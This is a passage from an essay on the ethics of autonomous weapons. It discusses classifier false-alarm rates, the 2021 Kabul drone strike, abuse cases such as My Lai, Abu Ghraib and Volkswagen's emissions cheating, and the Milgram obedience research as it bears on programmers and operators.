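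When in doubt, an attacker must presume that a person is protected. A programmer could turn this into a threshold like the one in Arkin's ethical governor, but no single threshold would suit every encounter. According to Melzer, the certainty required depends on the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to civilians. States also interpret the law differently, so two conscientious programmers in allied armies could write different rules about the same person. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the Red Cross guidance with the approach in the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual.

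### Rare fighters and false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that programmers get past all this and build a classifier that detects 99 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of civilians. In a district of 10,000 people, 50 of whom are fighters, it flags nearly all the fighters. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 9,950 people, which is 199 civilians. Of the 249 or so people it flags, only one in five is a fighter. The result is very different at a front line that most civilians have left:

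| | District | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters among 10,000 people | 50 | 5,000 |
| Fighters flagged | about 50 | 4,950 |
| Civilians flagged | 199 | 100 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 20% | 98% |

The code is the same in both places. If p is the share of fighters in the population, s the share of fighters that the software detects, and f the share of civilians that it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is

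sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When very few people are fighters, even a low rate of wrongly flagging civilians can produce more false alarms than correct flags. For 98 per cent of the flags in the district to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 10,000, rather than one in 50.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because armies do not target people at random. If an army uses good intelligence to send a drone to a house where half the occupants are fighters, the front-line figure applies. But then the civilians' safety depends mainly on the intelligence, which the programmer does not control.

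Checking the flagged people a second time would help if the errors were independent of those in the first check. With the same error rates, about 49 fighters and 4 civilians would remain flagged, so more than nine in ten would be fighters. But if the software flagged a man because he was digging beside a road at dusk, it would probably flag him again for the same reason.

In unconventional warfare, even an honest developer can easily mislead a buyer by testing the software on equal numbers of fighters and civilians and reporting that 98 per cent of its flags were right. Lucas (2013), in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, proposes an "Arkin test" that would catch this because it requires a machine to meet Arkin's standard at similar tasks and under similar circumstances. Lucas, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, thinks machines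 need to be reliable and lawful, but not ethical. Even by this modest standard, a good record against tanks is little evidence of how a weapon will perform in a market town.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, American forces watched a man in Kabul for about eight hours and still mistook him for a bomber. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans during the evacuation. The general in charge described what followed in a briefing (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). In 36 hours, his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, which repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the forces linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, when such a car stopped there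 at 8.52 in the morning.

The US military followed a car around Kabul as its driver picked up passengers, made stops and loaded containers. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. At 4.53 in the afternoon, two minutes after the car pulled into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the military hit it with a Hellfire missile, killing Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

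Almost everything that looked suspicious had an ordinary explanation, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. The Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan. Ahmadi's boss had handed him a laptop bag, which alarmed the analysts because, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, the airport attackers had used a computer bag. The containers held water for his home, where the supply was erratic. One of his stops was his employer's office, which the team did not recognise. When a man approached the car in the courtyard, they took him for an accomplice because he was with Ahmadi. He was Ahmadi's cousin and a former US military contractor.

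The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of law, according to the official summary of his inquiry, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021; CIVCAS means civilian casualties). Janes reported that he told reporters he had no reason to doubt the intelligence itself, and that the mistake was probably in linking it to a particular house and car.

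McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, but also that his forces had no time to establish a "pattern of life", the target's normal routine. Both statements can be true, because eight hours is long enough to follow a car but not to learn what its driver does on an ordinary day. Once the team suspected Ahmadi, they interpreted each new observation in light of that suspicion, so the long watch provided few independent checks.

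People made every decision in this attack, so it does not show that machines are worse than people. According to CBS News, video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time. A program that searched every frame for children might have alerted the team and saved lives. Just Security notes reports that CIA analysts elsewhere did see signs of children but could not warn the team in time.

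The strike weakens the argument that patience and good sensors will make robots safe. The team had hours of video from several aircraft and no aircrew at risk. Arkin's governor would have depended on the same intelligence. If the team had entered the car as a bomb and the courtyard as clear of civilians, the governor would have had no grounds to block the missile. It could have protected the aid office only if someone had put the office on a list. A program would not have feared another bombing, as the analysts surely did. But if its programmers had set it to treat a white Corolla, a computer bag and heavy containers as signs of a car bomb, it would have reached the same conclusion faster.

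### Opponents who learn the rules

Insurgents can study how a robot behaves and exploit it. Sharkey repeats a story from US special forces, who jokingly called SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun, the Taliban resupply vehicle. Fighters would supposedly hide until it had passed, tip it over and take the gun. The story is doubtful, since the three robots he describes went to Iraq and, as far as he could tell, never saw action, but the weakness it describes is plausible.

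Fighters can also exploit the robot's rules. If a robot spares everyone without a visible weapon, fighters will hide their weapons until the last moment. Melzer saw the same danger in the law. He argued that if full-time members of armed groups regained protection between attacks, the groups would have good reason to operate as farmers by day and fighters by night. A programmer who discovers such a trick will feel pressure to loosen the rule. If fighters start carrying rifles in grain sacks, adding men with sacks to the list of threats would make the robot effective again but endanger every farmer who carries grain. An insurgent group that gains recruits when foreigners kill civilians might even want the robot to make mistakes, and could arrange for it to see children with rifles.

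Soldiers also adapt robots in ways that even careful designers may not have intended. Sharkey describes the MARCbot, a cheap wheeled robot designed to look under vehicles with a camera, not to be a weapon. One American unit loaded its MARCbots with anti-personnel mines, sent them into alleyways where insurgents were waiting to ambush the soldiers, and blew up the robots beside the insurgents they found.

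### Wars that few people see

Programmers can correct a mistake only if somebody tells them about it. After the Kabul strike, officials first announced that they had stopped an attack, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". McKenzie says that his command acknowledged possible civilian casualties within about six hours. But JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) reports that the military knew about civilian casualties by 2 a.m. the next day and did not officially acknowledge the deaths until mid-September. The New York Times had to sue to obtain 66 redacted pages of the military's investigation.

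The team had taken the large fireball as a sign of explosives in the car, but the most likely cause was a propane tank. Reporters in Kabul found security-camera footage of Ahmadi's day. Without their work, the military might have filed the strike video as a successful attack on a car bomb. If a developer had then trained software on that video, the software would have learned to associate an aid worker's errands with terrorism. Just Security points out that strikes in remote parts of Afghanistan, Yemen and Somalia have not had this kind of scrutiny.

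Covert units make such errors harder to find. People who had worked with Talon Anvil, a secret American cell that ordered many of the strikes against Islamic State in Syria, told the New York Times that it often sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians. In 2019 the cell ordered a bombing that killed dozens of civilians, and the military hid it from the public. Even an acknowledged strike can leave doubt about who died. Airwars, which records civilian harm, describes an American strike that killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, alongside his sheep. More than a month later, it emerged that the military had opened an inquiry, and an official admitted that they were "no longer confident" they had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure.

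The CIA has been even less open. In 2009, Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator, asked the United States to explain how the agency accounted for the people its drones killed. The US government declined because the operations were covert. Sharkey cites Pakistani press reports that drones had killed 14 al-Qaeda leaders and perhaps more than 600 civilians, but adds that nobody knows the true civilian toll. Nobody could have calculated a false-alarm rate from such figures. Miller notes that Pakistan was not at war with the United States when these drones struck its tribal areas, so even how to apply rules written for battlefields was open to dispute.

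A government that fights through a proxy may know less about an attack than one that fights in secret, because it can arm a militia without sending anyone to watch how the militia uses the weapon. According to Melzer, international law has not settled how much control over an armed group makes a state responsible for the group's actions. Libya's civil war, in which foreign governments armed both sides, may be an early example. Miller reads a 2021 UN report as saying that a Kargu-2 drone tracked and attacked members of the Libyan National Army there in 2020 without human intervention. A programmer at the company that made the drone would have had little chance of finding out whether the drone had attacked the right people.

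### Arkin's own limits

Arkin did not intend his robots for unconventional warfare. Shortly before his 2009 book appeared, he wrote in a note for the American radio programme The World that he wanted armies to use them in total war and not where there were many civilians. He acknowledged that this ruled out many of the wars America was then fighting. He imagined robots working alongside soldiers on narrow tasks, such as countering snipers or clearing buildings. In a later article, he called this "bounded morality", meaning that a robot keeps to moral standards only in the situations its designers prepared it for. There he added guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone and high-intensity war between states to the suitable uses.

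These limits are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with his other work. His evidence of soldiers' misconduct came from Iraq, where they were fighting an insurgency, and he based one simulation on a Taliban funeral. Clearing buildings is also an odd task for a machine that should stay away from civilians, since civilians may be inside.

Arkin argues that a robot can hold fire because it need not protect itself, and this argument still has some force when civilians are present. It also has some legal support, because the certainty Melzer asks for depends partly on the danger to the attacker's own forces. An army has less excuse for shooting when in doubt if only a machine is at risk. A robot can also wait until someone shoots at it, and the path of a bullet is much better evidence than clothing. This makes countering snipers one of the more promising tasks for robots, provided they can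 tell who else is in the room.

But soldiers often shoot to protect other people. The Kabul team had nobody aboard the drone and fired because they believed that troops and evacuees at the airport were in danger. Using an expendable robot provides no extra time to decide in such a case, because delay would endanger others.

The case for narrow tasks is stronger. In a sealed strip of land with fences and warning signs, almost anyone who enters may be a fighter, so the same classifier makes far fewer mistakes. Limits on where and for how long a weapon operates generally have this effect. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin thought a ban premature but wanted armies to introduce such weapons gradually and under restrictions. But a fence protects civilians only while they stay outside it, and a defector or a lost farmer may cross even a well-marked one. In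 an insurgency, families return to their villages between battles, and a commander who cleared a street in the morning may find people shopping there by the afternoon.

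## What do past cases of institutional abuse show?

A programmer may know the right rule for a robot in a village full of civilians and still write a different one because an employer, a commander or a frightened government wants it. There is little public evidence about how weapons programmers behave under such pressure. There is far more about soldiers, psychologists and car engineers, because official investigators have interviewed them and read their messages. The comparison with programmers is imperfect, but these people also had written rules, superiors with urgent aims, and colleagues who objected.

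### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers massacred civilians in My Lai and another hamlet of Son My, a village in South Vietnam. The Army later appointed Lieutenant General William Peers to investigate how its officers had handled the massacre. According to his findings, which Famous Trials reproduces, the soldiers killed at least 175 people and possibly more than 400, almost all of them old men, women and children. C Company, which did most of the killing, met no resistance, and its only casualty was a man who shot himself in the foot.

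Peers found that directives at every level of command clearly required soldiers to protect civilians. But the brigade had rushed its training to deploy early, and many of its men had learned little about the Geneva Conventions or how to respond to an illegal order. The directives required soldiers to report war crimes to their commanding officer but did not explain what to do if he had taken part.

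The rules may also have been less clear than Peers thought. An article in Common Dreams (2008) argues that one command directive allowed troops to treat civilians in long-standing communist areas as the enemy, and that Peers obscured this by paraphrasing the directive instead of quoting it. However, the joint American and South Vietnamese campaign plan for 1968 warned that civilians in such areas might be there against their will. If the article is right, a conscientious programmer in 1968 would have had to choose between two conflicting official rules.

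Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz (1976), in *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up*, reprinted the main volume of Peers's report, which traces how the orders grew worse on the way down. The task force's staff told company commanders that most villagers were Viet Cong or sympathisers, and that civilians would have left for market by seven in the morning. Its commander, Frank Barker, ordered the houses burned and gave no instructions about civilians. Captain Ernest Medina then told C Company that they would find only the enemy, and that this was their chance to avenge friends whom mines and booby traps had killed. (A court-martial later acquitted Medina.)

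Obedience also helped to stop the killing. At about 9.20 one platoon received an order to cease fire and promptly complied, while another went on until perhaps 10.30. Peers thought that if any leader had raised the question of civilians the day before, he might have prevented the massacre or greatly limited it.

A scrupulous commander was not a sufficient safeguard either. Peers found that the captain of B Company neither condoned nor tolerated mistreatment of Vietnamese people. Yet that same morning, about ten of his men may have killed as many as 90 people in another hamlet. They too had heard that only Viet Cong and sympathisers lived there.

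### Hugh Thompson's complaint

Hugh Thompson flew a scout helicopter low over My Lai and marked wounded civilians with smoke so that the infantry would help them. When he returned from refuelling, he found many of them dead. He landed beside a ditch full of bodies and asked the soldiers there to help the survivors. As he took off, his crew chief saw a sergeant shooting into the ditch.

Thompson then landed between the advancing troops and a bunker where villagers were hiding. He told his two crewmen to cover him with their machine guns, coaxed the villagers out, and called down a larger helicopter, which carried them to safety in two trips. Afterwards the crew pulled a living child out of the ditch and flew the child to hospital. In his US Senate speech *Tribute to Hugh Thompson, Lawrence Colburn, and Glenn Andreotta*, Cleland (1998) credits the three men with saving 11 lives.

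Before noon Thompson reported the killings to his company commander, and other airmen backed him up. His complaint then went up the chain of command:

| Officer | What he did with the complaint |
|---|---|
| Major Watke, Thompson's company commander | Told Barker, who was running the operation. Thought Barker was lying when he denied it, but waited until ten that night to tell his own superior |
| Lieutenant Colonel Holladay, aviation battalion commander | Decided not to wake the general |
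| Brigadier General Young, assistant division commander | Said later that he had heard only of a quarrel between pilots and infantry. Peers did not believe him |
| Major General Koster, division commander | Had already cancelled an order to go back and count the dead. Chose the commander of the brigade involved to investigate |
| Colonel Henderson, brigade commander | Interviewed Thompson, then reported that 20 civilians had died by accident |

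According to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, Henderson said he gathered 30 to 40 men from C Company, complimented them on their performance, and asked them as a group whether they had seen any atrocities. He left Thompson off the list of witnesses in his written report.

The task force claimed 128 enemy dead but only three captured weapons, which should have worried anyone who read the figures. Someone also altered a report of 69 dead, attributing the deaths to artillery and moving them 600 metres from the location C Company had given.

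Thompson acted on his conscience and saved the people he could reach, but his report did not expose the massacre. His superiors gave him a medal whose citation described a crossfire that had never happened. After the story broke, he received death threats, and a powerful congressman tried to have him court-martialled. In 1998, thirty years after the massacre, the Army gave him a medal for what he had actually done.

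The My Lai massacre began to come to light when Ronald Ridenhour, a veteran who had heard rumours of it, collected soldiers' accounts on his own and wrote to the Secretary of Defense in March 1969. Of the 30 people whom the Peers inquiry listed for involvement in the massacre or its cover-up, military courts convicted only Lieutenant William Calley. Officials later cut his life sentence to ten years.

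### Abu Ghraib

Between October and December 2003, American military police at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, beat detainees, kept them naked for days, set dogs on them and photographed them in sexual poses. Major General Antonio Taguba's *Article 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade* found that the guards' battalion had received no training in running a prison. The battalion held 6,000 to 7,000 detainees, although Army doctrine expected it to handle about 4,000, and insurgents often fired mortars into the compound.

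Army rules barred military police from interrogations. But in September 2003 a team from the prison at Guantanamo Bay recommended that guards be "actively engaged in setting the conditions" for successful questioning. Taguba found no formal order for the brigade to do this. Instead, interrogators made remarks to individual guards, such as "Make sure he has a bad night", and praised them when detainees talked.

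Sergeant Javal Davis, one of the accused, said he had never seen any written rules for the wing. He had stayed silent because he assumed someone would have spoken up if anything was wrong. If every guard reasoned like this, each would take the others' silence as evidence that the abuse was permitted. Another guard, Jason Kennel, was told to take away detainees' clothes and bedding, and said "they needed to give me paperwork" for that. His demand was sensible because a written order shows who gave it.

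A team of military police, legal and medical experts inspected prisons across Iraq from 13 October to 6 November, during or close to the time of many of the abuses. It concluded that nobody had directed the brigade to change its procedures to help interrogators. That was true of the formal orders, but Taguba found otherwise when he read what guards and witnesses had told criminal investigators. A review of a weapon's approved code could similarly miss an informal change to its settings.

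Some people behaved well. William Kimbro, a Navy dog handler, refused to take part in improper interrogations despite considerable pressure. Lieutenant David Sutton, from another military police company, stopped an abuse and reported it. Joseph Darby, a specialist in the guards' own company, gave the photographs to military investigators in January 2004, and Taguba was assigned to investigate within three weeks. Darby had asked for anonymity, but Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, named him at a televised hearing that May. After threats from people in his home town, Darby could not safely return there.

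Investigators disagreed about how far up the chain of command the blame went. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Special Defense Department Briefing on Results of Investigation of Military Intelligence Activities* (2004) explains that Taguba studied the military police, while Generals George Fay and Anthony Jones studied military intelligence. When the U.S. Army (2004) announced the Fay-Jones results, it attributed the abuse mainly to a small group of soldiers and contractors. According to Slate, the same inquiry faulted the top commander in Iraq for confusing guidelines but recommended no action against him. A panel under James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, found no official policy of abuse but found responsibility at higher levels. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers, the most senior of whom was a staff sergeant.

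These explanations are compatible. Some guards were cruel, and their superiors had put them in a place where cruelty earned praise. The second fact matters more for programmers, because a company can screen out sadists but will still reward staff who deliver what the customer wants.

### Australian special forces in Afghanistan

Justice Paul Brereton investigated Australia's special forces for the military's inspector-general and found credible information that soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents. His report, published with redactions in November 2020, identified 25 current or former personnel as perpetrators or accessories. Brereton wrote that none of the killings was a disputable decision in the heat of battle. Poor training cannot explain these findings, because the troops were experienced, highly selected and knew the law of war.

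The pressure on soldiers came mostly from their patrol commanders, usually sergeants or corporals, who could advance or end a young soldier's career. Brereton found credible information that some had ordered new men to shoot a prisoner as a first kill, a practice called "blooding", and that soldiers then placed weapons or radios beside bodies to make the dead look like fighters. Operational reports routinely used stock phrases that made the killings appear to fit the rules of engagement. Brereton found no evidence that senior officers knew, though he held them morally responsible for what happened under their command.

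Afghans had complained for years, but officers tended to dismiss them as Taliban propagandists or people after compensation. Some soldiers also had misgivings, but speaking up could end a career in a small, close regiment. The inquiry started after Samantha Crompvoets, a sociologist whom the special forces' commander had hired to study their culture, heard accounts of unlawful killings. Brereton recommended promoting people who had helped expose misconduct, to signal to other soldiers that the institution had changed.

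Police brought the first murder charge in March 2023, against the former soldier Oliver Schulz, over the 2012 death of an Afghan man. Three months later, a judge in a defamation case found on the balance of probabilities that Ben Roberts-Smith, a highly decorated soldier, had been involved in the murders of four unarmed men. Roberts-Smith denies it and lost his appeal in 2025. By the end of that year, no criminal court had convicted an Australian soldier of any of the killings.

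However, a court had sentenced David McBride in 2024 to five years and eight months in prison. McBride, a military lawyer, leaked documents that the national broadcaster used in 2017 to report on such killings. He did so partly because he believed the military was investigating its soldiers too aggressively, which makes it hard to see him simply as a hero.

### The psychologists

Psychologists resemble programmers more closely than soldiers do. They train for years, belong to a profession with a code of ethics, and sell technical knowledge to people who want results. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA hired two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, to help question prisoners. Both had worked on an Air Force programme that taught American personnel to resist torture, and they adapted its methods for use on the prisoners. One of these methods was waterboarding, which makes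 a person feel they are drowning.

In December 2014, the US Senate's intelligence committee reported that the psychologists Mitchell and Jessen had never carried out a real interrogation and had no specialist knowledge of al-Qaeda, according to the published summary of its investigation. The CIA waterboarded one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, at least 83 times in August 2002. The psychologists also assessed whether detainees were fit for further interrogation, including detainees they had interrogated themselves. The company they founded received $81 million. The CIA accepted some of the committee's criticisms but maintained that the programme had produced useful intelligence. Mitchell and Jessen have said that they acted lawfully, on the government's instructions.

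Much of this would look familiar to an engineer. Experts took a technique designed for one purpose, used it for another, and gave assurances that lawyers relied on. The Justice Department's 2002 approval even specified that interrogators would restrict a detainee's breathing for 20 to 40 seconds at a time. The CIA's inspector general later found that interrogators had used far more water than the approved description suggested. The people who judged the method also had an interest in its success, as a manufacturer does when it tests its own weapon.

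But unlike programmers, Mitchell and Jessen were in the room and took part. People at headquarters were at a distance, as programmers are. In August 2002, staff at the secret prison reported that the treatment of Abu Zubaydah had brought some of them close to tears, and several wanted to leave. Headquarters told them to continue. The following January, the CIA's chief of interrogations announced that he would have nothing more to do with the programme, which he expected to end in disaster, but it continued.

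The American Psychological Association is a closer comparison to programmers, since its officials worked on rules in offices and harmed nobody directly. Its 2002 ethics code let psychologists follow the law or a "governing legal authority" when it conflicted with their ethical duties and they could not resolve the conflict. In 2005 the association set up a task force on national security, most of whose members worked for the military or intelligence agencies. After meeting for a weekend, the task force concluded that psychologists could ethically assist interrogations.

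Jean Maria Arrigo, a member of the task force, objected publicly and faced personal attacks from colleagues. In 2015 an independent review by the lawyer David Hoffman supported much of what she had said. He found that association officials had colluded with defence officials to keep the guidelines loose, chiefly to please the Pentagon, a large employer of psychologists. Several of the people he named rejected his findings and sued him. After the review, the association's council voted almost unanimously to bar members from national security interrogations.

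The strength of a profession's code therefore depends on the body that writes it. The American Psychiatric Association faced the same government but took a firmer position, telling its members in 2006 not to take part directly in interrogations, though the Pentagon could still use psychologists.

### Volkswagen

Unlike these people, Volkswagen's engineers wrote code, and they did not have war as an excuse. In 2006 they realised that a new diesel engine could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides and still satisfy the company's other requirements. So they wrote software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. It turned the pollution controls up during the test and down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

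When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that some engineers had objected to the software that deceived emissions tests, and that a manager had told them to go ahead and not get caught. Later, when parts began to fail because cars were staying in test mode on the road, engineers made the software better at distinguishing tests from normal driving. They were by then treating the deception as an ordinary technical problem. About 11 million cars carried the software.

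Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them. They could do this because the cars were available for anyone to hire. Outsiders would find it much harder to catch a weapon that behaved well on the army's test range and differently in combat.

A company might have less reason to cheat a customer who can cancel a contract than a regulator it regards as a nuisance. But if the army itself wanted the difference, nobody would have a reason to find it.

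### From these cases to programmers

The time that each abuse took to come out varied enormously:

| Case | Began | Became public | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Lai | March 1968 | November 1969 | A veteran's letter and a reporter |
| Abu Ghraib | October 2003 | April 2004 | A guard who handed over photographs, then television |
| Australian special forces | Mostly 2009–2013 | 2017–2020 | A leak, reporters and an official inquiry |
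| CIA interrogations | 2002 | 2005–2014 | Reporters and a Senate committee |
| Volkswagen | 2006 | September 2015 | Engineers outside the company |

The abuse at Abu Ghraib came out fastest. An insider there had photographs and took them to criminal investigators outside his chain of command. CBS News' *Iraqi POW Abuse Report Excerpts* dates the public scandal to the network's broadcast of the pictures. Thompson had only his own account and his crew's, and he reported to officers who answered to the same general as the men he was accusing.

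Most of those who resisted were outside the group doing the harm. Thompson flew with an aviation unit, Kimbro belonged to the Navy, Sutton served in another company, and Arrigo did not work for the military. Darby is the main exception. These cases are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense because outsiders owe the group less loyalty and have not heard the same briefings. A programmer's closest colleagues are insiders, with the same employer, the same deadline and usually the same view of what the product is for.

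Thompson and Darby also saw the victims, Thompson from a low-flying helicopter and Darby in photographs. A programmer might see only a line in a log recording that the weapon had engaged a target. Programmers also won't always know what they are contributing to. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, point out that teams now write programs of millions of lines and that no member knows the whole program. An engineer who improves a steering-angle sensor might not learn that a colleague uses it to detect a test.

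Volkswagen's emissions deception lasted nine years, even though its engineers had all the advantages that programmers tend to have over soldiers. Programmers are calmer and safer, most can resign without facing a court-martial, and their tools usually record who changed which line of code.

### Would machines have behaved better?

Arkin treats atrocities as a reason to build ethical robots. He mentions the damage My Lai did to public opinion and morale, and collects military writers' explanations for war crimes. Lin and colleagues use the 2006 survey of troops in Iraq and also discuss, more generally, soldiers who attack civilians to avenge their comrades. On this reading, the abuses are human failures that machines could avoid or at least record.

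A robot would not commit some of the worst acts, such as raping a villager, humiliating a prisoner for enjoyment or shooting a farmer to impress a sergeant. A drone that could recognise children and had a firm rule against shooting them would have behaved far better at My Lai than C Company did. The massacre is a challenge to anyone who thinks human judgement is valuable in itself, because human judgement did not protect the villagers who were shot in the ditch.

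But Arkin's list of causes, like the survey, includes both soldiers' emotions and pressures that would also affect whoever sets up a machine, such as unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to identify, rapid turnover of commanders and demands for a high body count. If Barker's staff had configured a robot for Son My, they would presumably have entered the same information they gave the company commanders, that the civilians had gone to market.

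Robots would also replace some of the people who might refuse criminal orders, and a commander who sent twenty drones instead of soldiers would leave fewer witnesses. Peers noted that many men in the two companies had committed no crimes. They failed to report what they had seen, but Ridenhour pieced the story together from soldiers who talked.

The hope that robots will record abuses has a practical problem, because several of these abuses were recorded and still not promptly exposed. An Army photographer took pictures at My Lai but kept the incriminating ones from his superiors, and the Army reporter beside him wrote a misleading story. A helmet camera filmed the 2012 killing over which police charged Schulz. Military investigators originally accepted that the shooting was self-defence, and the public saw the film only when Australian television broadcast it in 2020. The CIA videotaped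 interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and another prisoner, and destroyed the tapes in 2005.

A robot's log would help if it went automatically to someone the unit could not overrule. Otherwise, the people with the most to hide would control the log. Lin and colleagues also worry that a robot that reported everything could damage trust within a squad. Soldiers who disliked being watched might leave the robot at the base.

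Machines can also kill because they malfunction, without anyone being cruel or giving a bad order. In 2007, a malfunctioning semi-autonomous South African cannon killed nine soldiers on its own side.

### What notorious cases cannot show

These cases are famous because they went terribly wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often conscience fails. They leave out the thousands of engineers who write honest emissions software, because that work prompts no inquiry, and this makes failure look more common. They also leave out any abuse that everyone successfully concealed, which has the opposite effect.

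The Schlesinger panel reported that American forces had held about 50,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq by August 2004, and that investigators had confirmed 66 cases of abuse, or about one for every 760 detainees. Many inquiries were still unfinished. The rate is certainly too low, because it counts only abuse that somebody reported and an investigator confirmed. Arkin cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which a third of the men who had been in moderate combat, and all those in heavy combat, had witnessed atrocities or helped to kill non-combatants. These figures do not give a rate of offending either, because many men can witness the same atrocity.

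Behaviour varied even within a bad institution. Taguba praised two other battalions in the brigade that ran Abu Ghraib, which guarded detainees competently with little help from brigade headquarters. Bad conditions made abuse more likely but not inevitable, and better mid-level leaders reduced the risk.

The failure of Thompson's complaint shows both the use of such cases and the danger of arguing from them. If each of the five officers who handled it had an even chance of insisting on a proper investigation, and they decided independently, all five would fail to do so only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). But an army at war handles many complaints, and only the ones that fail this badly become famous, so this case alone does not establish that the officers' decisions were linked.

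The officers' actions are better evidence. Watke took the complaint to the man responsible for the operation. Koster gave the investigation to the commander of the brigade under suspicion, then accepted his report without checking it. A sixth officer in the same chain would probably have changed very little, but a criminal investigator from outside the division would at least have had no operation of his own to defend.

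## Do operators keep their own judgement under pressure?

When a programmer has written a bad rule or a commander has approved a bad target list, the operator is often the last person who can stop the attack. Armies that use targeting software usually name the operator when critics ask who is in control. But operators add protection only if they are willing to refuse, and refusing is harder when a superior wants the attack or when the machine seems to have better information than they do.

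### Obedience to people

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram began experiments at Yale University in which he told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer was instructed to punish another man's wrong answers with electric shocks that rose in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The other man was an actor who received no shocks but cried out in pain and demanded to be released. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four scripted phrases, finally telling him that he had no other choice. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

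Milgram ran many other versions, and the results varied widely. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6 per cent gave the maximum shock. Eight features of the set-up affected the rate, including how forcefully the experimenter gave instructions, how far he was from the volunteer, whether other people in the room refused, and how directly the volunteer dealt with the victim. When the experimenter left and gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of volunteers obeyed to the end. When volunteers did a supporting task while someone else pressed the switch, 37 out of 40 continued to the end. This last result is a concern for relying on programmers' ethics, because programmers' work is nearly always a supporting task.

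Ethical rules now prevent anyone from repeating Milgram's full experiment. In 2009 Jerry Burger, an American psychologist, repeated it only up to 150 volts, the point at which the victim first demands to be let out. He stopped there because most of Milgram's volunteers who passed that point had continued to the end. Of Burger's 40 volunteers, 70 per cent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in the matching version of Milgram's study. In 2017 a Polish team also stopped early, and 90 per cent of its 80 volunteers went as far as they were asked. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) used a computer-generated victim in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*. Volunteers who could see and hear her became distressed although they knew she was not real, which suggests that a victim on a screen can still affect an operator.

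Milgram's volunteers may have continued because they believed in the project and wanted to help it succeed, rather than out of obedience. Only the fourth of the experimenter's scripted prompts sounded like an order, and volunteers who heard it nearly always refused. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, saw the same thing when they restaged the experiment with 14 professional actors immersed in their characters. The actors who identified more with the experimenter than with the victim gave stronger shocks. Fourteen actors are weak evidence on their own, but the pattern fits Milgram's data. A later study of Milgram's archive also found that volunteers who thought the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so his headline figures probably overstate people's willingness to hurt a stranger.

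If this reading is right, a persuasive briefing may be more dangerous than a blunt order. Operators usually share their commander's cause, and many have lost friends to the enemy. Before My Lai, Captain Medina reminded his men of the friends they had lost.

### What orders do to the sense of agency

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has studied how following orders affects people's sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own action. She measures it partly by how long people think the interval between an action and its effect lasts. As Salatino, Prével and colleagues explain in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), people judge this interval to be shorter when they act voluntarily than when they are passive. If it seems longer, researchers infer that the person has a weaker sense of agency. This method has an advantage over asking people directly, since they may then give whatever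 answer makes them look good.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent gave the victim real, painful shocks, sometimes by choice and sometimes on the commander's orders. Agents showed a weaker sense of agency when they obeyed than when they chose. Commanders also showed a weaker sense of agency when they had someone else carry out their orders, so there may be nobody in a chain of command who feels fully responsible for the harm.

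Military experience seems to matter, though not always in the same direction. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, ran a similar experiment in which officer cadets and privates could shock someone for money, either freely or under orders. They concluded that working in a strict hierarchy can weaken the sense of agency even when people choose freely, but that this effect was smaller in senior cadets, who train to take responsibility, than in privates. However, the brain-imaging study *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* found that officer cadets felt less agency than civilians when they disobeyed, even if they did so to help someone. An officer who refuses a bad order may therefore feel less sure that the refusal is their own act.

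These differences in perceived time are small, and nobody has shown that they predict who will refuse an unlawful order, so they are better evidence about people's sense of responsibility than about their behaviour.

### Deference to machines

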